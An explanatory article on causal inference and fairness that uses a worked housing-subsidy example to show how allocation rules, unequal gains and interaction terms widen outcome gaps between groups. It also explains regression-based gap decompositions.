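# When a Resource Helps One Group More Than Another: How Allocation Rules Contribute to Outcome Gaps

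## How can an allocation rule widen a gap between groups?

Governments, schools, hospitals and banks hand out resources meant to improve people's lives, such as housing subsidies, extra teachers, places in training programmes and loans on good terms. An allocation rule determines who receives such a resource and how much they get. A caseworker may apply the rule by judgement, a statute may set it out in points and thresholds, or software may compute it. Researchers in statistics, epidemiology, sociology and computer science have studied how these rules can widen gaps between groups. The same resource can help one group more than another, and if the group that gains more was already ahead, handing out the resource widens the gap. This can happen even when the rule ignores group membership.

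The outcome, Y, is whatever the decision-maker hopes to improve, such as income, exam results or survival. The resource, A, is what the rule allocates. It can be yes-or-no, like a voucher, or come in amounts, like hours of tutoring. Treatment intensity is the amount a person receives or, for a yes-or-no resource, the share of a group that receives it. The sensitive attribute, S, is membership in a group defined by a protected trait, such as race or sex. Other characteristics, X, are everything else the decision-maker knows about a person, from qualifications to home address. The outcome gap is the difference in average Y between two groups.

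A decision-maker controls A but only partly controls Y. *Making Decisions that Reduce Discriminatory Impact* (Kusner, Russell and colleagues, 2019) defines an "impact" as an event caused jointly by controllable decisions and uncontrollable outside factors. In the paper's example, a law school decides whom to admit, but what those students earn five years later also depends on employers, who may discriminate.

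### What would have happened otherwise

Saying that a resource caused an outcome means comparing what happened with what would have happened without the resource. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022), a glossary for epidemiologists, gives the example of an umbrella. Saying that the umbrella kept someone dry means that, without it, the person would have got wet, or at least would have been more likely to. Statisticians write this comparison with two potential outcomes per person. Y(1) is the person's outcome with the resource, and Y(0) is the same person's outcome without it. The person's gain is Y(1) − Y(0). A woman who would earn $340,000 over ten years with a housing subsidy and $250,000 without one gains $90,000 from it.

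Nobody can observe both her income with the subsidy and her income without it, since she either gets the subsidy or does not. The statistician Paul Holland called this the fundamental problem of causal inference in 1986, and *A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects* (Liu, Liu and Xu, 2025) starts from this problem. Researchers get around it by working with averages. If a lottery decides which members of a group receive the subsidy, winners and losers are alike on average, so the losers' mean income can stand in for what the winners would have earned without it. Comparing the two groups' mean incomes gives the expected benefit, which is the average gain for people with given characteristics, but each person's own gain remains unknown. Without a lottery, the researcher has to assume that only chance determined who received the subsidy among people with the same recorded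 characteristics, and the data usually cannot confirm this.

Two potential outcomes per person are enough only if one person's income does not depend on who else gets a subsidy, which may not be true for housing. In the 2019 paper, Kusner and colleagues imagine two equally qualified neighbours of different races and enough money to help one of them move. If the majority-group neighbour moves, others follow, property prices fall, and the minority neighbour left behind earns 10,000 dollars a year instead of the 50,000 they would have earned with a subsidy. If the minority neighbour moves instead, the one who stays still earns 60,000. The example further down leaves out such spillovers, which keeps the arithmetic simple and probably makes real housing programmes look better than they are.

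Y(1) and Y(0) differ only in whether a person receives the resource. They don't require us to know what that person would earn as a member of another race, which is useful because it is hard to say what intervention would change someone's race. Yu and Elwert (2023) base their whole analysis of gaps on this approach in *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*. The difference between the groups' average Y(0) is the baseline gap, the outcome gap that would exist if nobody received the resource.

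### What the rule can reach

A causal graph shows such dependencies as arrows from causes to their effects. *Pragmatic Fairness* (Gultchin, Guo and colleagues, 2023) uses a graph that suits most allocation problems. Arrows run from group S and characteristics X to the resource A, because the rule may use either, and from S, X and A to the outcome Y. S and X may also be associated, for instance because one group went to worse schools.

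The allocation rule determines only the arrows into A. Formally, it is p(A | S, X), the probability that a person in group S with characteristics X receives the resource. Changing the rule changes these probabilities but not the arrows into the outcome, Y. Gultchin and colleagues describe a company that redesigns its outreach to attract a more balanced pool of job applicants. The company can choose which events to recruit at, but it cannot change a group's cultural preference for one industry over another. A rule that ignores S removes only the arrow from S to A. Group membership can still affect, through X, who gets the resource, and it still affects the outcome.

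The arrows don't show whether S and A affect Y separately or jointly. The graph is identical whether a subsidy adds the same amount to everyone's income or twice as much in one group as in the other, so we need an equation to tell these cases apart.

### A housing subsidy in numbers

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Interventions for Fairness*, an earlier version of the 2019 paper, supply one. Two people compete for a single subsidy to move to a neighbourhood with good transport links. Income over the next ten years, in thousands of dollars, equals a person's qualifications, plus 100 with the subsidy, plus a further 50 if the recipient belongs to the majority group w, plus noise. The extra 50 reflects discrimination against the minority group b. A planner who wants the largest total income gives the subsidy to the person from w, because 150 is more than 100. (The preprint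 attaches a condition about the two people's qualifications, but these count equally whoever moves, so they drop out of the comparison.)

The same 100 and 50 can be used for a programme large enough to have group averages. Suppose that without the subsidy, members of w would earn 300 on average and members of b would earn 280. The subsidy raises earnings by 150 in w and 100 in b. The rule gives it to 60% of w and 40% of b, choosing recipients by lottery within each group. These figures are made up and are not estimates for actual housing subsidies.

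| Thousands of dollars over ten years | Group w | Group b | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average if nobody has the subsidy | 300 | 280 | 20 |
| Average gain from the subsidy | 150 | 100 | 50 |
| Average if everybody has the subsidy | 450 | 380 | 70 |
| Share that receives it under the rule | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Average under the rule | 390 | 320 | 70 |

Group w averages 300 + 0.6 × 150 = 390, and group b averages 280 + 0.4 × 100 = 320. The programme makes both groups richer, w by 90 and b by 40, but widens the gap between them from 20 to 70.

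A linear model reproduces all of this. Let S be 1 for members of w and 0 for members of b, and let A be 1 for people with the subsidy and 0 for people without it:

Y = 280 + 20·S + 100·A + 50·(S × A) + U

The constant, 280, is the average income in group b without the subsidy. The coefficient on S, 20, is the baseline gap. The coefficient on A, 100, is what the subsidy adds in group b only, because the model includes the product S × A, though readers often mistake it for the effect on everyone. If S were 1 for b instead, the same data would give a coefficient of 150 on A. The product S × A, the interaction term, equals 1 only for members of w who have the subsidy, and its coefficient, 50, is the extra amount that the subsidy adds in w. U represents everything else about a person and averages zero within each combination of group and subsidy.

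The effect of the subsidy is therefore 100 + 50·S. An effect whose size depends on group membership is called a moderated effect. According to Liu and colleagues, political scientists most often study such effects using a linear model with a product term. With two groups and a yes-or-no resource, the model's assumption of straight lines is harmless, because four coefficients can match any four averages exactly. The assumption starts to matter when the resource comes in amounts or when the model includes other characteristics.

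### Unequal shares and unequal gains

If a rule picks recipients by lottery within each group, the gap in the example is 20 + 150 × (share of w) − 100 × (share of b), where each share is the fraction of that group that receives the resource. The rule can widen the gap through the shares, the difference in gains, or both.

Unequal shares can widen the gap without any interaction. If the subsidy were worth 100 in both groups, shares of 60% and 40% would produce averages of 360 and 320, a gap of 40, which is twice the baseline. Unequal gains can also widen the gap on their own. If the gains were 150 and 100 and the rule gave the subsidy to 50% of each group, the averages would be 375 and 330, a gap of 45. Members of b would have the same chance of a subsidy as members of w, but the programme would still leave them 25 further behind on average than they would have been without it. Separately,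 unequal shares add 20 and unequal gains add 25, for a total of 45. Together they add 50, because the group with the larger gain also has the larger share, so the separate effects don't fully account for the 50.

The lottery within each group rules out one more source of divergence. Yu and Elwert show that two groups with equal shares receiving the resource and equal average gains can still move apart if the resource goes to the people who gain most in one group and to people at random in the other. They call this differential selection. Selection on gains is the general term for how well a rule reaches the people within a group who gain most, and the lottery makes it zero in the example.

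The interaction can do harm, but Kusner and colleagues point out in the 2018 preprint that it also allows a rule to shrink the difference between a person's expected outcome and the outcome the same person would have had in the other group. If the subsidy added the same amount for everybody, no allocation could shrink that counterfactual difference. An allocation could still shrink the gap between group averages by giving group b the larger share.

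Giving everyone the resource does not solve the problem by itself either. If everybody in the example received the subsidy, the averages would be 450 and 380, and the gap would be 70, as large as under the lopsided rule. Public health researchers call gaps that open in this way "intervention-generated inequalities". *A systematic review of the effectiveness of individual, community and societal level interventions at reducing socioeconomic inequalities in obesity amongst children* lists the points at which they can arise: efficacy, provision or access, uptake, and compliance. Efficacy corresponds to unequal gains, while the others mostly concern who ends up with the resource and so correspond to unequal shares.

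Advantaged people do not always get more than disadvantaged people out of a programme that is open to everyone, although *Unequal Gain of Equal Resources across Racial Groups* endorses Ceci and Papierno's claim that they do. Fivian, Harris-Fry and colleagues (2025), in *Can nutrition-sensitive agriculture interventions address intersectional inequalities in women's diets?*, analysed a programme in Odisha, India, in which women's groups watched and discussed videos on farming and nutrition. Every woman in the programme villages could take part. Among 3,294 mothers, the better-off, the better-educated and those outside the officially recognised "scheduled tribes" attended more and ate more varied diets. Yet disadvantaged women often gained more from attending, which narrowed the inequality in diets. The exception was women with two disadvantages, such as poorer women from scheduled tribes,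 who gained less than women with one. Attendance was voluntary, and the study did not adjust for other differences between the women who attended and those who did not, so some of the apparent gain may be due to those differences.

Kim, Nethery and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference*, asked which coal-fired power plants in the United States should get scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the smoke. They used 2005 death rates among enrollees in Medicare, the public health insurance mainly for older people, across about 35,000 ZIP codes. By their estimates, 99% of installations would protect health, but the poorest quarter of ZIP codes would benefit less than the rest. Choosing plants to maximise the total benefit produced a larger disparity than a rule with a fairness constraint. In their model, the benefit to a ZIP code depends on how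 much of a plant's pollution the wind carries there and how strongly local health responds, so poor areas could benefit less because of a smaller reduction in pollution, a weaker health response, or both.

### The rule's part and the world's part

In the housing example, the gap between w and b is 70, and 20 of that would exist without the programme. The other 50 depends on the rule. Discrimination made the groups gain different amounts from the subsidy, and the rule determined how many people in each group received it. If the groups are of equal size, splitting the same number of subsidies 20% to w and 80% to b would have put b ahead, at 360 to w's 330. These figures are given in the example, but a researcher studying a real programme sees only the 390 for w, the 320 for b and who received the subsidy. The researcher has to infer from those records what each group would have earned without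 the subsidy and how much it added for each.

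## What does the interaction term measure, and what does it not?

Suppose the researcher knows all four average incomes in the housing example (280 without the subsidy and 380 with it in b, 300 and 450 in w). These averages aren't enough to determine how much of each group's income comes from the interaction. They establish only that the subsidy adds 50 more in w than in b, and even the 50 depends on our choosing to compare incomes by subtraction.

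### Three parts of an expected outcome

Gultchin and colleagues write the expected outcome of a person in group s with characteristics x, who receives an amount a of the resource, as a sum:

expected outcome = f(s, x) + g(a, s, x) + h(a, x)

The function f does not contain a, so no allocation rule can change it. The function h contains a but not s, so a given amount of the resource adds the same through h for people with the same characteristics in either group. Only g contains both a and s, so the resource's effect on such people can differ by group only through g.

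One of their test cases is a programme of child care and home visits for premature babies with low birth weight. Here a is the number of days a child spends in the programme, the outcome is a cognitive test score at age three, and s records whether the mother is white. The function f contains differences in scores that no number of days could change, h is the effect of the days that both groups share, and g is any extra effect for one group. The functions can take any shape, so the hundredth day can add less than the first. The linear model of the housing subsidy is a simple case, with f = 280 + 20·S, h = 100·A and g = 50·(S × A).

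We find a rule's effect on group s by averaging each part over the amounts the rule gives to people in that group. The averaged h is the same for both groups only if the rule gives them the same amounts, although Gultchin and colleagues describe it as unaffected by group membership. With shares of 60% and 40%, h averages 60 in w and 40 in b, so unequal shares can widen a gap without any interaction.

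The three-part form can represent any outcome. Gultchin and colleagues show this in a footnote by setting f and h to zero and putting the whole outcome into g. The argument is correct, but it also means the size of g depends partly on how one chooses to divide the outcome among f, g and h.

### Five ways to write one subsidy

Each row below splits the housing example differently, where a is 1 for people with the subsidy and 0 for people without it. The last column is the average of g in w, where 60% receive the subsidy, minus the average of g in b, where 40% do.

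| What h holds | f (w / b) | h | g in w | g in b | Gap in average g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and g holds the whole gain | 300 / 280 | 0 | 150a | 100a | 50 |
| The gain in b | 300 / 280 | 100a | 50a | 0 | 30 |
| The gain in w | 300 / 280 | 150a | 0 | −50a | 20 |
| The mean of the two gains | 300 / 280 | 125a | 25a | −25a | 25 |
| Nothing, and g holds everything | 0 / 0 | 0 | 300 + 150a | 280 + 100a | 70 |

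All four group averages are the same in every row. For example, members of w with the subsidy earn 450 on average, which is 300 + 125 + 25 in the row where h holds the mean gain. But the amount of the total gap of 70 attributed to the interaction takes five different values across the rows, from 20 to 70.

More data would not determine f, g and h. With two groups and a yes-or-no resource, there are four averages to match, but f has two values, h has two and g has four, so there are eight unknowns. A larger sample only makes the estimates of the four averages more precise. In general, moving any function of s and x from f into g, or any function of a and x from h into g, leaves every prediction unchanged.

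The rows that keep the baseline incomes in f differ only in how much of the gain is treated as common to both groups. If h = k·a, the gap in average g is 50 − 0.2·k, where 0.2 is the difference between the shares of each group that receive the subsidy. If the rule had given the subsidy to half of each group, the gap in average g would be 25 in all four of these rows. So the choice of k affects this gap exactly when the rule gives the subsidy to unequal shares of the two groups.

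In all five rows, g with the subsidy minus g without it is 50 larger in w than in b. This difference is constant because f drops out when we compare people with and without the subsidy, and h drops out when we compare the groups. The coefficient on S × A in the linear model is this difference between differences. It measures how unequal the gains are, but doesn't identify which group's gain is unusual.

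A normalisation is an extra condition that picks one split from all the equivalent ones. For allocation problems, a natural condition is that g is zero for anyone who does not receive the resource, since f then holds the baseline gap and g holds only the programme's effect. This condition does not determine k, and choosing k means deciding whose gain counts as normal. The same difference of 50 is a bonus for w if b's gain is the norm, and a shortfall for b if w's gain is the norm. Kusner and colleagues wrote their original equation as a boost for w, although the discrimination behind it is against b. A reader who wants to know what the subsidy would add in a society without discrimination might prefer to use w's gain as the norm.

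Statisticians who want to interpret prediction models have proposed their own normalisation. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) object that "contradictory" models can represent the same function when effects can move freely between the parts. They define a pure interaction as the variation in the outcome that no smaller set of variables can represent. When they converted models trained on several datasets to this form, the effects changed a great deal, and some contradicted the originals. According to *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024), every part must average zero and be uncorrelated with the others.

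If the four combinations of group and subsidy get equal weight, the pure interaction is +12.5 for members of w who have the subsidy and members of b who don't, and −12.5 for everyone else. The difference between differences is still 50, but under the 60/40 rule g now averages 2.5 in both groups, so the gap in average g is zero. Another version weights each combination by how often it occurs in the data. This forces g to average zero within each group under the rule that produced the data, so the interaction could never contribute to the gap under that rule, which is the one an auditor wants to examine. Weighting by frequency is sensible for interpreting a prediction model, because it attributes as much as possible to each variable alone, but it would be a bad way to judge an allocation rule.

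Gultchin and colleagues estimate f, g and h with a neural network that has one component for each, and their equation has no normalisation. They acknowledge that g could "subsume" f and h, report that they did not see this happen, and suggest extra regularisation (a penalty during training that discourages some solutions) as a safeguard. Their observation is some reassurance, but g could still absorb part of f or h, and how much it absorbs will depend on the network's design and training. This matters for any fairness constraint that a designer places on g.

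### Equal on one scale, unequal on another

The difference between differences does not depend on the split, but it does depend on the scale. In another made-up example, a training programme raises the share of people who find work from 10% to 20% in group b and from 30% to 40% in group w. Both groups gain 10 percentage points, but the share doubles in group b and rises by only a third in group w.

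| | Group b | Group w |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate without the programme | 10% | 30% |
| Success rate with the programme | 20% | 40% |
| Difference | 10 points | 10 points |
| Risk ratio | 2.0 | 1.33 |
| Odds ratio | 2.25 | 1.56 |

The risk ratio is the rate with the programme divided by the rate without it. The odds ratio is the same calculation using odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In b, the rate rises from 10% to 20%, so the odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. With S equal to 1 for members of w, a linear model fitted to these data has a coefficient of zero on S × A. A logistic model, which uses the logarithm of the odds, has a coefficient of about −0.37. An analyst using the linear model would correctly report that the programme helps both groups equally, and an analyst using the logistic model would correctly report that it helps w less.

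Disagreements like this are normal. Hernán and Robins, in the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), point out that if a treatment has an effect in at least one group, and the groups' risks would have differed without it, then the effects must differ between the groups on the difference scale or the ratio scale. *Generalizing and transporting causal inferences from randomized trials* (2024) makes a similar point about whether people who join trials respond differently from people who don't. An assumption of no interaction is unlikely to hold on both scales, so investigators need background knowledge to decide on which scale, if any, to make it. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, conclude that finding an interaction on some scale is "relatively uninteresting", since it shows only that both factors affect the outcome.

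The same goes for outcomes such as income. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) notes that a nonlinear change of scale may remove an interaction. If the housing subsidy raised everyone's income by half, members of w would gain 150 on an income of 300, and members of b would gain 140 on an income of 280. The interaction would be 10 in dollars and zero in logarithms of income.

No rescaling can remove an interaction in which the resource helps one group and harms the other. Hernán and Robins invent a population in which heart transplants raise women's risk of death from 40% to 60% and lower men's from 60% to 40%. The risk difference and the risk ratio both show harm to women and benefit to men. VanderWeele and Knol give a real example, a trial of two breast cancer therapies, only one of which included tamoxifen. Among patients under 50 with low levels of progesterone receptors, the three-year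 disease-free rate was higher without tamoxifen, while in every other group it was higher with it. Such a difference between groups matters even if there is enough of the treatment for everybody.

When a resource is scarce and helps everyone, the difference scale is usually the right one. A decision-maker has a fixed number of units to hand out, and each unit adds to the total the difference between the recipient's outcome with it and without it. VanderWeele and Knol illustrate this with 100 doses of a drug. In one group the drug raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5%, and in another from 4% to 9%. The ratios, 2.5 and 2.25, favour the first group, but 100 doses would cure three extra people there and five in the second. The ratios mislead because the groups have different baselines.

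They find the same reversal in real data on asbestos, smoking and lung cancer. Asbestos multiplies the risk of lung cancer by about 6 in non-smokers, from 0.11% to 0.67%, and by less than 5 in smokers, from 0.95% to 4.5%. Removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives, even though the ratio is larger for non-smokers, because asbestos adds about 3.6 percentage points to smokers' risk and only about 0.6 to non-smokers' risk.

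Epidemiologists mostly accept this argument but usually don't act on it. According to *Choosing statistical models to assess biological interaction as a departure from additivity* (2023), the STROBE reporting guidelines for observational studies described a consensus in 2007 that absolute risks are better suited to public health and clinical decisions. But when Knol and colleagues reviewed 75 studies from leading epidemiology journals in 2009, 61% assessed whether effects differed between groups and only one reported the result on the difference scale. VanderWeele and Knol suspect that researchers report the multiplicative result for convenience, since standard software for logistic regression prints it automatically.

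A better argument for ratios is that they may vary less from one population to another. In one comparison of 78 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of earlier studies), effects differed significantly between the pooled studies in 35% of cases when measured as differences and 27% when measured as risk ratios. VanderWeele and Knol are not sure whether ratios are really more stable or the statistical tests for variation in them are only weaker. If ratios are more stable, that is a reason to apply a ratio estimated in one population to another, then convert it into differences using each group's own baseline before allocating the resource. Hernán and Robins recommend reporting the absolute risks with and without treatment in every group, which lets readers compute either measure.

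The choice of scale also affects whether we conclude that the gap has narrowed. If everyone in the training example takes part, the gap between w and b stays at 20 percentage points, but members of w go from three times as likely to find work as members of b to twice as likely. A decision-maker who thinks an extra thousand dollars matters more to a poor family than to a rich one can take differences in the logarithm of income instead of differences in dollars.

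### Does the group change the effect?

Even once the scale is fixed, "the subsidy adds 50 more in w" can mean either that people in w gain more, on average, than people in b, or that belonging to w makes a person gain more. Epidemiologists often use "effect modification" and "interaction" interchangeably for these two claims, but VanderWeele (2009), in *On the Distinction Between Interaction and Effect Modification*, defines the two terms separately.

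Effect modification compares the average gain among people who are in fact members of each group:

E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S = w] ≠ E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S = b]

E stands for the average, and the vertical bar restricts it to members of the group. Causal interaction needs potential outcomes with two entries, where Y(a, s) is what a person's outcome would be with resource a and group s:

E[Y(1, w) − Y(0, w)] ≠ E[Y(1, b) − Y(0, b)]

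Here both averages are taken over the same people, and the inequality means that changing their group would change the resource's effect on them. Effect modification involves one hypothetical intervention, on the resource. Causal interaction adds a second, on group membership, and researchers disagree about whether that intervention makes sense for a trait like race.

*Estimating Causal Moderation Effects with Randomized Treatments and Non-Randomized Moderators* (Bansak, 2024) illustrates the distinction with an example. Researchers randomly assign some towns in a developing country to a training programme for local officials, and find that it improves public services more in towns with more officials per head. This finding is enough to decide where to send the trainers next, but it doesn't show whether hiring more officials would make the training work better, because towns with many officials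 may differ in other ways that explain the larger improvement.

VanderWeele and Knol make the same point about a randomised housing programme meant to keep homeless adults out of hospital. If the programme works better for participants with part-time jobs, the city can prioritise people with jobs. But it cannot conclude that finding jobs for the others would make their housing more effective, since having a job may only be a sign of better mental health.

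Effect modification and interaction can each occur without the other. In VanderWeele's example of effect modification without interaction, the effect of a blood pressure drug depends on a gene that also determines hair colour. The drug works differently in people with different hair colours, but dyeing someone's hair would not change its effect.

A subgroup comparison can also miss an interaction that exists. Suppose a drug lowers the weight of obese children by 10 units, full exercise increases that effect by 5, and a diet with the maximum amount of sugar reduces it by 5. The average child is at 0.6 on a sugar scale from 0 to 1, which reduces the drug's effect by 3 units. If researchers could set exercise themselves, the drug would lower weight by 12 units in children who exercised fully and by 7 in children who did not exercise, so there is an interaction. But suppose sugar makes children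 hyperactive, so that those who exercise fully also eat the most sugar, and those who don't exercise eat none. A trial that compared these two groups without changing their exercise would find that the drug lowers weight by 10 units in both. Exact cancellation like this is unlikely in practice, as VanderWeele says, but partial cancellation is not, and it can make a subgroup comparison badly understate an interaction.

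Randomising the resource is enough to measure effect modification by a characteristic that people had beforehand, but not causal interaction, because the characteristic itself was not randomised. To measure causal interaction, Bansak's method also requires that, among people with the same recorded background, the moderator (the variable on which the effect depends) is unrelated to their potential outcomes, and that every kind of background includes people with each value of the moderator. These are the usual assumptions of observational studies, applied to the moderator, and an analyst who looks at sex, race and education needs them to hold separately for each.

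Effect modification is enough for auditing an allocation rule, and for all the arithmetic in the housing example, because a rule doesn't change anyone's group. *Inferential challenges when assessing racial/ethnic health disparities in environmental research* defends treating race as a modifier of the harm from air pollution on the same grounds, since researchers need to imagine intervening on the pollution but not on race. But a city that wants to remove the extra 50, for instance by prosecuting employers who discriminate, has to know what causes it.

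### What may stand behind the group

Hernán and Robins describe an example in which heart transplants raise the risk of death from 30% to 60% among Romans but have no average effect among Greeks. This may be because Greek surgeons are better. Nationality would then be a surrogate for the quality of surgery, and better surgery in Rome could remove the difference in effect.

VanderWeele and Robins (2007), in *Four Types of Effect Modification*, sort such cases by the causal path between the modifier and the outcome. In their example, a person's genotype directly changes how well a drug works. The mother's genotype modifies the effect indirectly, by influencing her child's genotype. The person's hair colour is a proxy, because it results from the same genotype. The mother's hair colour is linked to the person's genotype only through a common cause, the mother's genotype. Neither hair colour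 affects the outcome, though both genotypes do. Once an analyst holds fixed every direct cause of the outcome except the drug, the other variables no longer modify the drug's effect.

Race in a housing programme can be a modifier of several of these kinds at once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the subsidy adds 180 for people from better-off families and 80 for everyone else, whatever their race. If 70% of w and 20% of b come from better-off families, the average gains are 0.7 × 180 + 0.3 × 80 = 150 in w and 0.2 × 180 + 0.8 × 80 = 100 in b, the same as before. If past discrimination made the families in b poorer, race is an indirect modifier. If race and family income are related only because both depend on where people's grandparents settled, race is a modifier by common cause. Family income may itself stand in for something else, such as savings or contacts.

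An analyst who adds family income to x will find no interaction between race and the subsidy. At each income level, w and b gain equally, so the whole gain can go into h(a, x) and g can be zero. But the allocation has not changed. A lottery still gives the subsidy to 60% of w and 40% of b, and the gap between the groups is still 70.

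## How much of an observed gap comes from unequal effects?

A researcher who finds a gap of 70 between w and b will want to know how much comes from b receiving the subsidy less often and how much from the subsidy doing less for b. Social scientists have split gaps along these lines since 1955, when the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for comparing rates in two populations. For example, two populations' death rates may differ partly because one population is older and partly because people of the same age die at different rates. In 1973 the economists Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca did much the same for wages, using regression. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) reports that neither economist knew of Kitagawa's paper. It also shows that the methods coincide only when the outcome is yes-or-no, the explanatory variables are all categories, and the analyst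 fits a linear regression by least squares. Several hundred papers now call the method the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition.

### Splitting the gap with regression

The method starts with a separate regression for each group. In the housing example, the fitted lines are:

income in w = 300 + 150·A

income in b = 280 + 100·A

A group's average income is the height of its line at the group's share of recipients, so w averages 300 + 150 × 0.6 = 390. The gap therefore comes from differences in shares, slopes and intercepts. Valuing w's extra 20 percentage points of access at b's slope gives 0.2 × 100 = 20. Economists call this the explained part of the gap and the other 50 the unexplained part.

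Economists often treat the unexplained part as a measure of discrimination. Jann (2008), in *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*, warns that it also contains the effects of any group differences the regression leaves out. In the housing example, it also contains the baseline gap of 20, which has nothing to do with the subsidy. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, a study of ethnic and gender gaps in the UK, interprets the unexplained part as "differential vulnerability", meaning that the same circumstances affect some groups more than others, but acknowledges that unobserved factors also contribute. Under that interpretation, b's vulnerability would be 50, although unequal gains from the subsidy account for only 30.

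Yu and Elwert identify two assumptions under which the regression version has a causal meaning. Among people in the same group with the same recorded characteristics, chance alone must determine who gets the resource, and the linear regression must be correct for each group. The second assumption is strong because one slope per group means that everyone in the group gains the same amount, so the method cannot account for a rule that gives the resource to the group members who gain most.

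### Four parts of a gap

Yu and Elwert drop the regression lines and work directly with potential outcomes. A person's outcome is Y(0), plus the gain if the person receives the resource. So a group's average outcome is its average Y(0) plus the average of A × gain. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which is positive when the people who are more likely to receive the resource are also the ones who gain more from it. Subtracting b's average from w's gives four parts that add up to the gap:

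- baseline = E_w[Y(0)] − E_b[Y(0)]
- prevalence = E_b[gain] × (E_w[A] − E_b[A])
- effect = E_w[A] × (E_w[gain] − E_b[gain])
- selection = Cov_w(A, gain) − Cov_b(A, gain)

E_w is the average in group w, so E_w[A] is the share of w that receives the subsidy. The sum holds for any population in which one person's outcome does not depend on who else gets the resource. Estimating its parts also requires that receipt be random among people with the same recorded characteristics, and that people with each set of characteristics have some chance of getting the resource and some chance of going without.

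In the housing example, the baseline part is 20, the prevalence part is 100 × 0.2 = 20, and the effect part is 0.6 × 50 = 30. The selection part is zero because the rule picks recipients by lottery.

Each part is also the amount by which the gap would change in a sequence of interventions:

| Intervention | Average in w | Average in b | Gap | Part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 390 | 320 | 70 | |
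| Reshuffle recipients at random within each group | 390 | 320 | 70 | Selection, 0 |
| Raise b's share from 40% to 60% | 390 | 340 | 50 | Prevalence, 20 |
| Withdraw the subsidy from everybody | 300 | 280 | 20 | Effect, 30 |

The remaining 20 is the baseline gap. Withdrawing the subsidy makes both groups poorer, so hardly anyone would recommend it. Yu and Elwert use it because a decision-maker could withdraw the resource but could not give b the gains that w has. A policymaker can also stop partway, for instance after raising b's share.

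### Why the parts change size

We could instead have equalised access by lowering w's share to 40%. Then w would average 360 and the gap would fall from 70 to 40. The prevalence part is now 30 and the effect part is 20. Oaxaca called this an "index number problem" in 1973, and Jann describes several ways around it.

Each group's average benefit can be drawn as a rectangle whose width is the share of the group that receives the resource and whose height is the average gain among recipients. The rectangle for w is 0.6 by 150, with an area of 90, and the one for b is 0.4 by 100, with an area of 40. If b's rectangle is laid on top of w's, the uncovered area of 50 consists of a strip from w's extra width (0.2 × 100 = 20), a strip from its extra height (0.4 × 50 = 20) and a corner that exists only because w has both (0.2 × 50 = 10). The numbers change between versions of the decomposition because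 each version handles the corner differently.

| What happens to the corner | Baseline | Prevalence | Effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It goes to the effect part | 20 | 20 | 30 | |
| It goes to the prevalence part | 20 | 30 | 20 | |
| Half goes to each | 20 | 25 | 25 | |
| It stands alone, seen from b | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| It stands alone, seen from w | 20 | 30 | 30 | −10 |

Kitagawa's two-part formula splits the corner in half. The last two rows come from what Jann calls the threefold decomposition, which has a separate interaction part. (Jann's version also adds the baseline gap to the effect part, which gives 40 and 50.) From w's side both strips already include the corner, so the analyst has to subtract it once. The sign of the interaction part therefore depends on which group's side the analyst starts from. Its size is also easy to misread, because the 10 is the coefficient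 on S × A (50) multiplied by the difference in shares (0.2). If both groups had the same share, this part would be zero however unequal the gains were.

Fivian and colleagues used this kind of split in their study of women's diets in Odisha. They divided inequality into parts due only to different participation rates, only to different benefits from participating, and to both at once. Their labels for these parts come from mediation analysis, which treats group membership as a cause of participation.

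The choice of reference is less arbitrary than it seems, as long as the analyst says which intervention the numbers describe. Raising b's share to 60% shrinks the gap by 20, and cutting w's share to 40% shrinks it by 30. If the groups are the same size and the number of subsidies is fixed, giving half of each group a subsidy shrinks the gap by 25, as in Kitagawa's version.

Some economists avoid choosing a group by taking the slope from a single regression on everybody, but Jann shows that this can go wrong. In the housing example, with groups of equal size, recipients earn 422 on average and non-recipients earn 288, so the pooled slope is 134. The average gain is 125. The extra 9 arises because recipients are more often members of w, who earn more for other reasons too, so the analyst ends up using group membership itself to explain part of the gap between the groups. Jann recommends adding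 a group indicator to the pooled regression, which gives a slope of 125 here.

Swapping the labels "treated" and "untreated" also changes the results. If going without the subsidy is the treatment, the baseline part is the gap there would be if everybody had the subsidy, which is 70. The prevalence part is still 20, and the selection part does not change. The effect part becomes 0.4 × (−150 + 100) = −20, because withholding the subsidy from 40% of w lowers that group's average outcome more than withholding it from 40% of b would lower b's. For a subsidy, "nobody has it" is the natural starting point. But when a hospital is choosing between two drugs, neither is the obvious one to label "untreated", and Yu and Elwert say the labelling is then a substantive decision for anyone interpreting the baseline and effect parts.

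### When the rule finds the people who gain most

So far everyone's chance of a subsidy has depended only on their group. Now suppose half of w would gain 200 from the subsidy and the other half 100, so the average is still 150. The rule gives the subsidy to everyone in the high-gain half and to one fifth of the low-gain half. This is still 60% of w, but the average benefit across the group is now 110 (0.5 × 200 + 0.1 × 100), compared with 90 under the lottery. Average income in w rises to 410, and the gap grows from 70 to 90. The baseline, prevalence and effect parts are unchanged, and the selection part is 20.

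A regression would not isolate this 20. If both halves of w would earn 300 without the subsidy, recipients in w earn 483 on average and the rest of w earns 300, so the fitted slope for w is 183. Multiplying the difference in slopes, 83, by w's share, 0.6, gives 50. An analyst would report all 50 as a difference in the subsidy's effect on the two groups, although only 30 of it is.

Economists use a related measure called "sorting on gains", the average gain among recipients minus the average gain in the whole group. In group w it is 183 − 150 = 33, and multiplying it by the share of recipients, 0.6, gives the covariance, 20. When people choose for themselves, Yu and Elwert interpret the covariance as a sign of how far their choices follow their gains. When an official or a doctor decides, it measures how well the decision-maker targets the resource.

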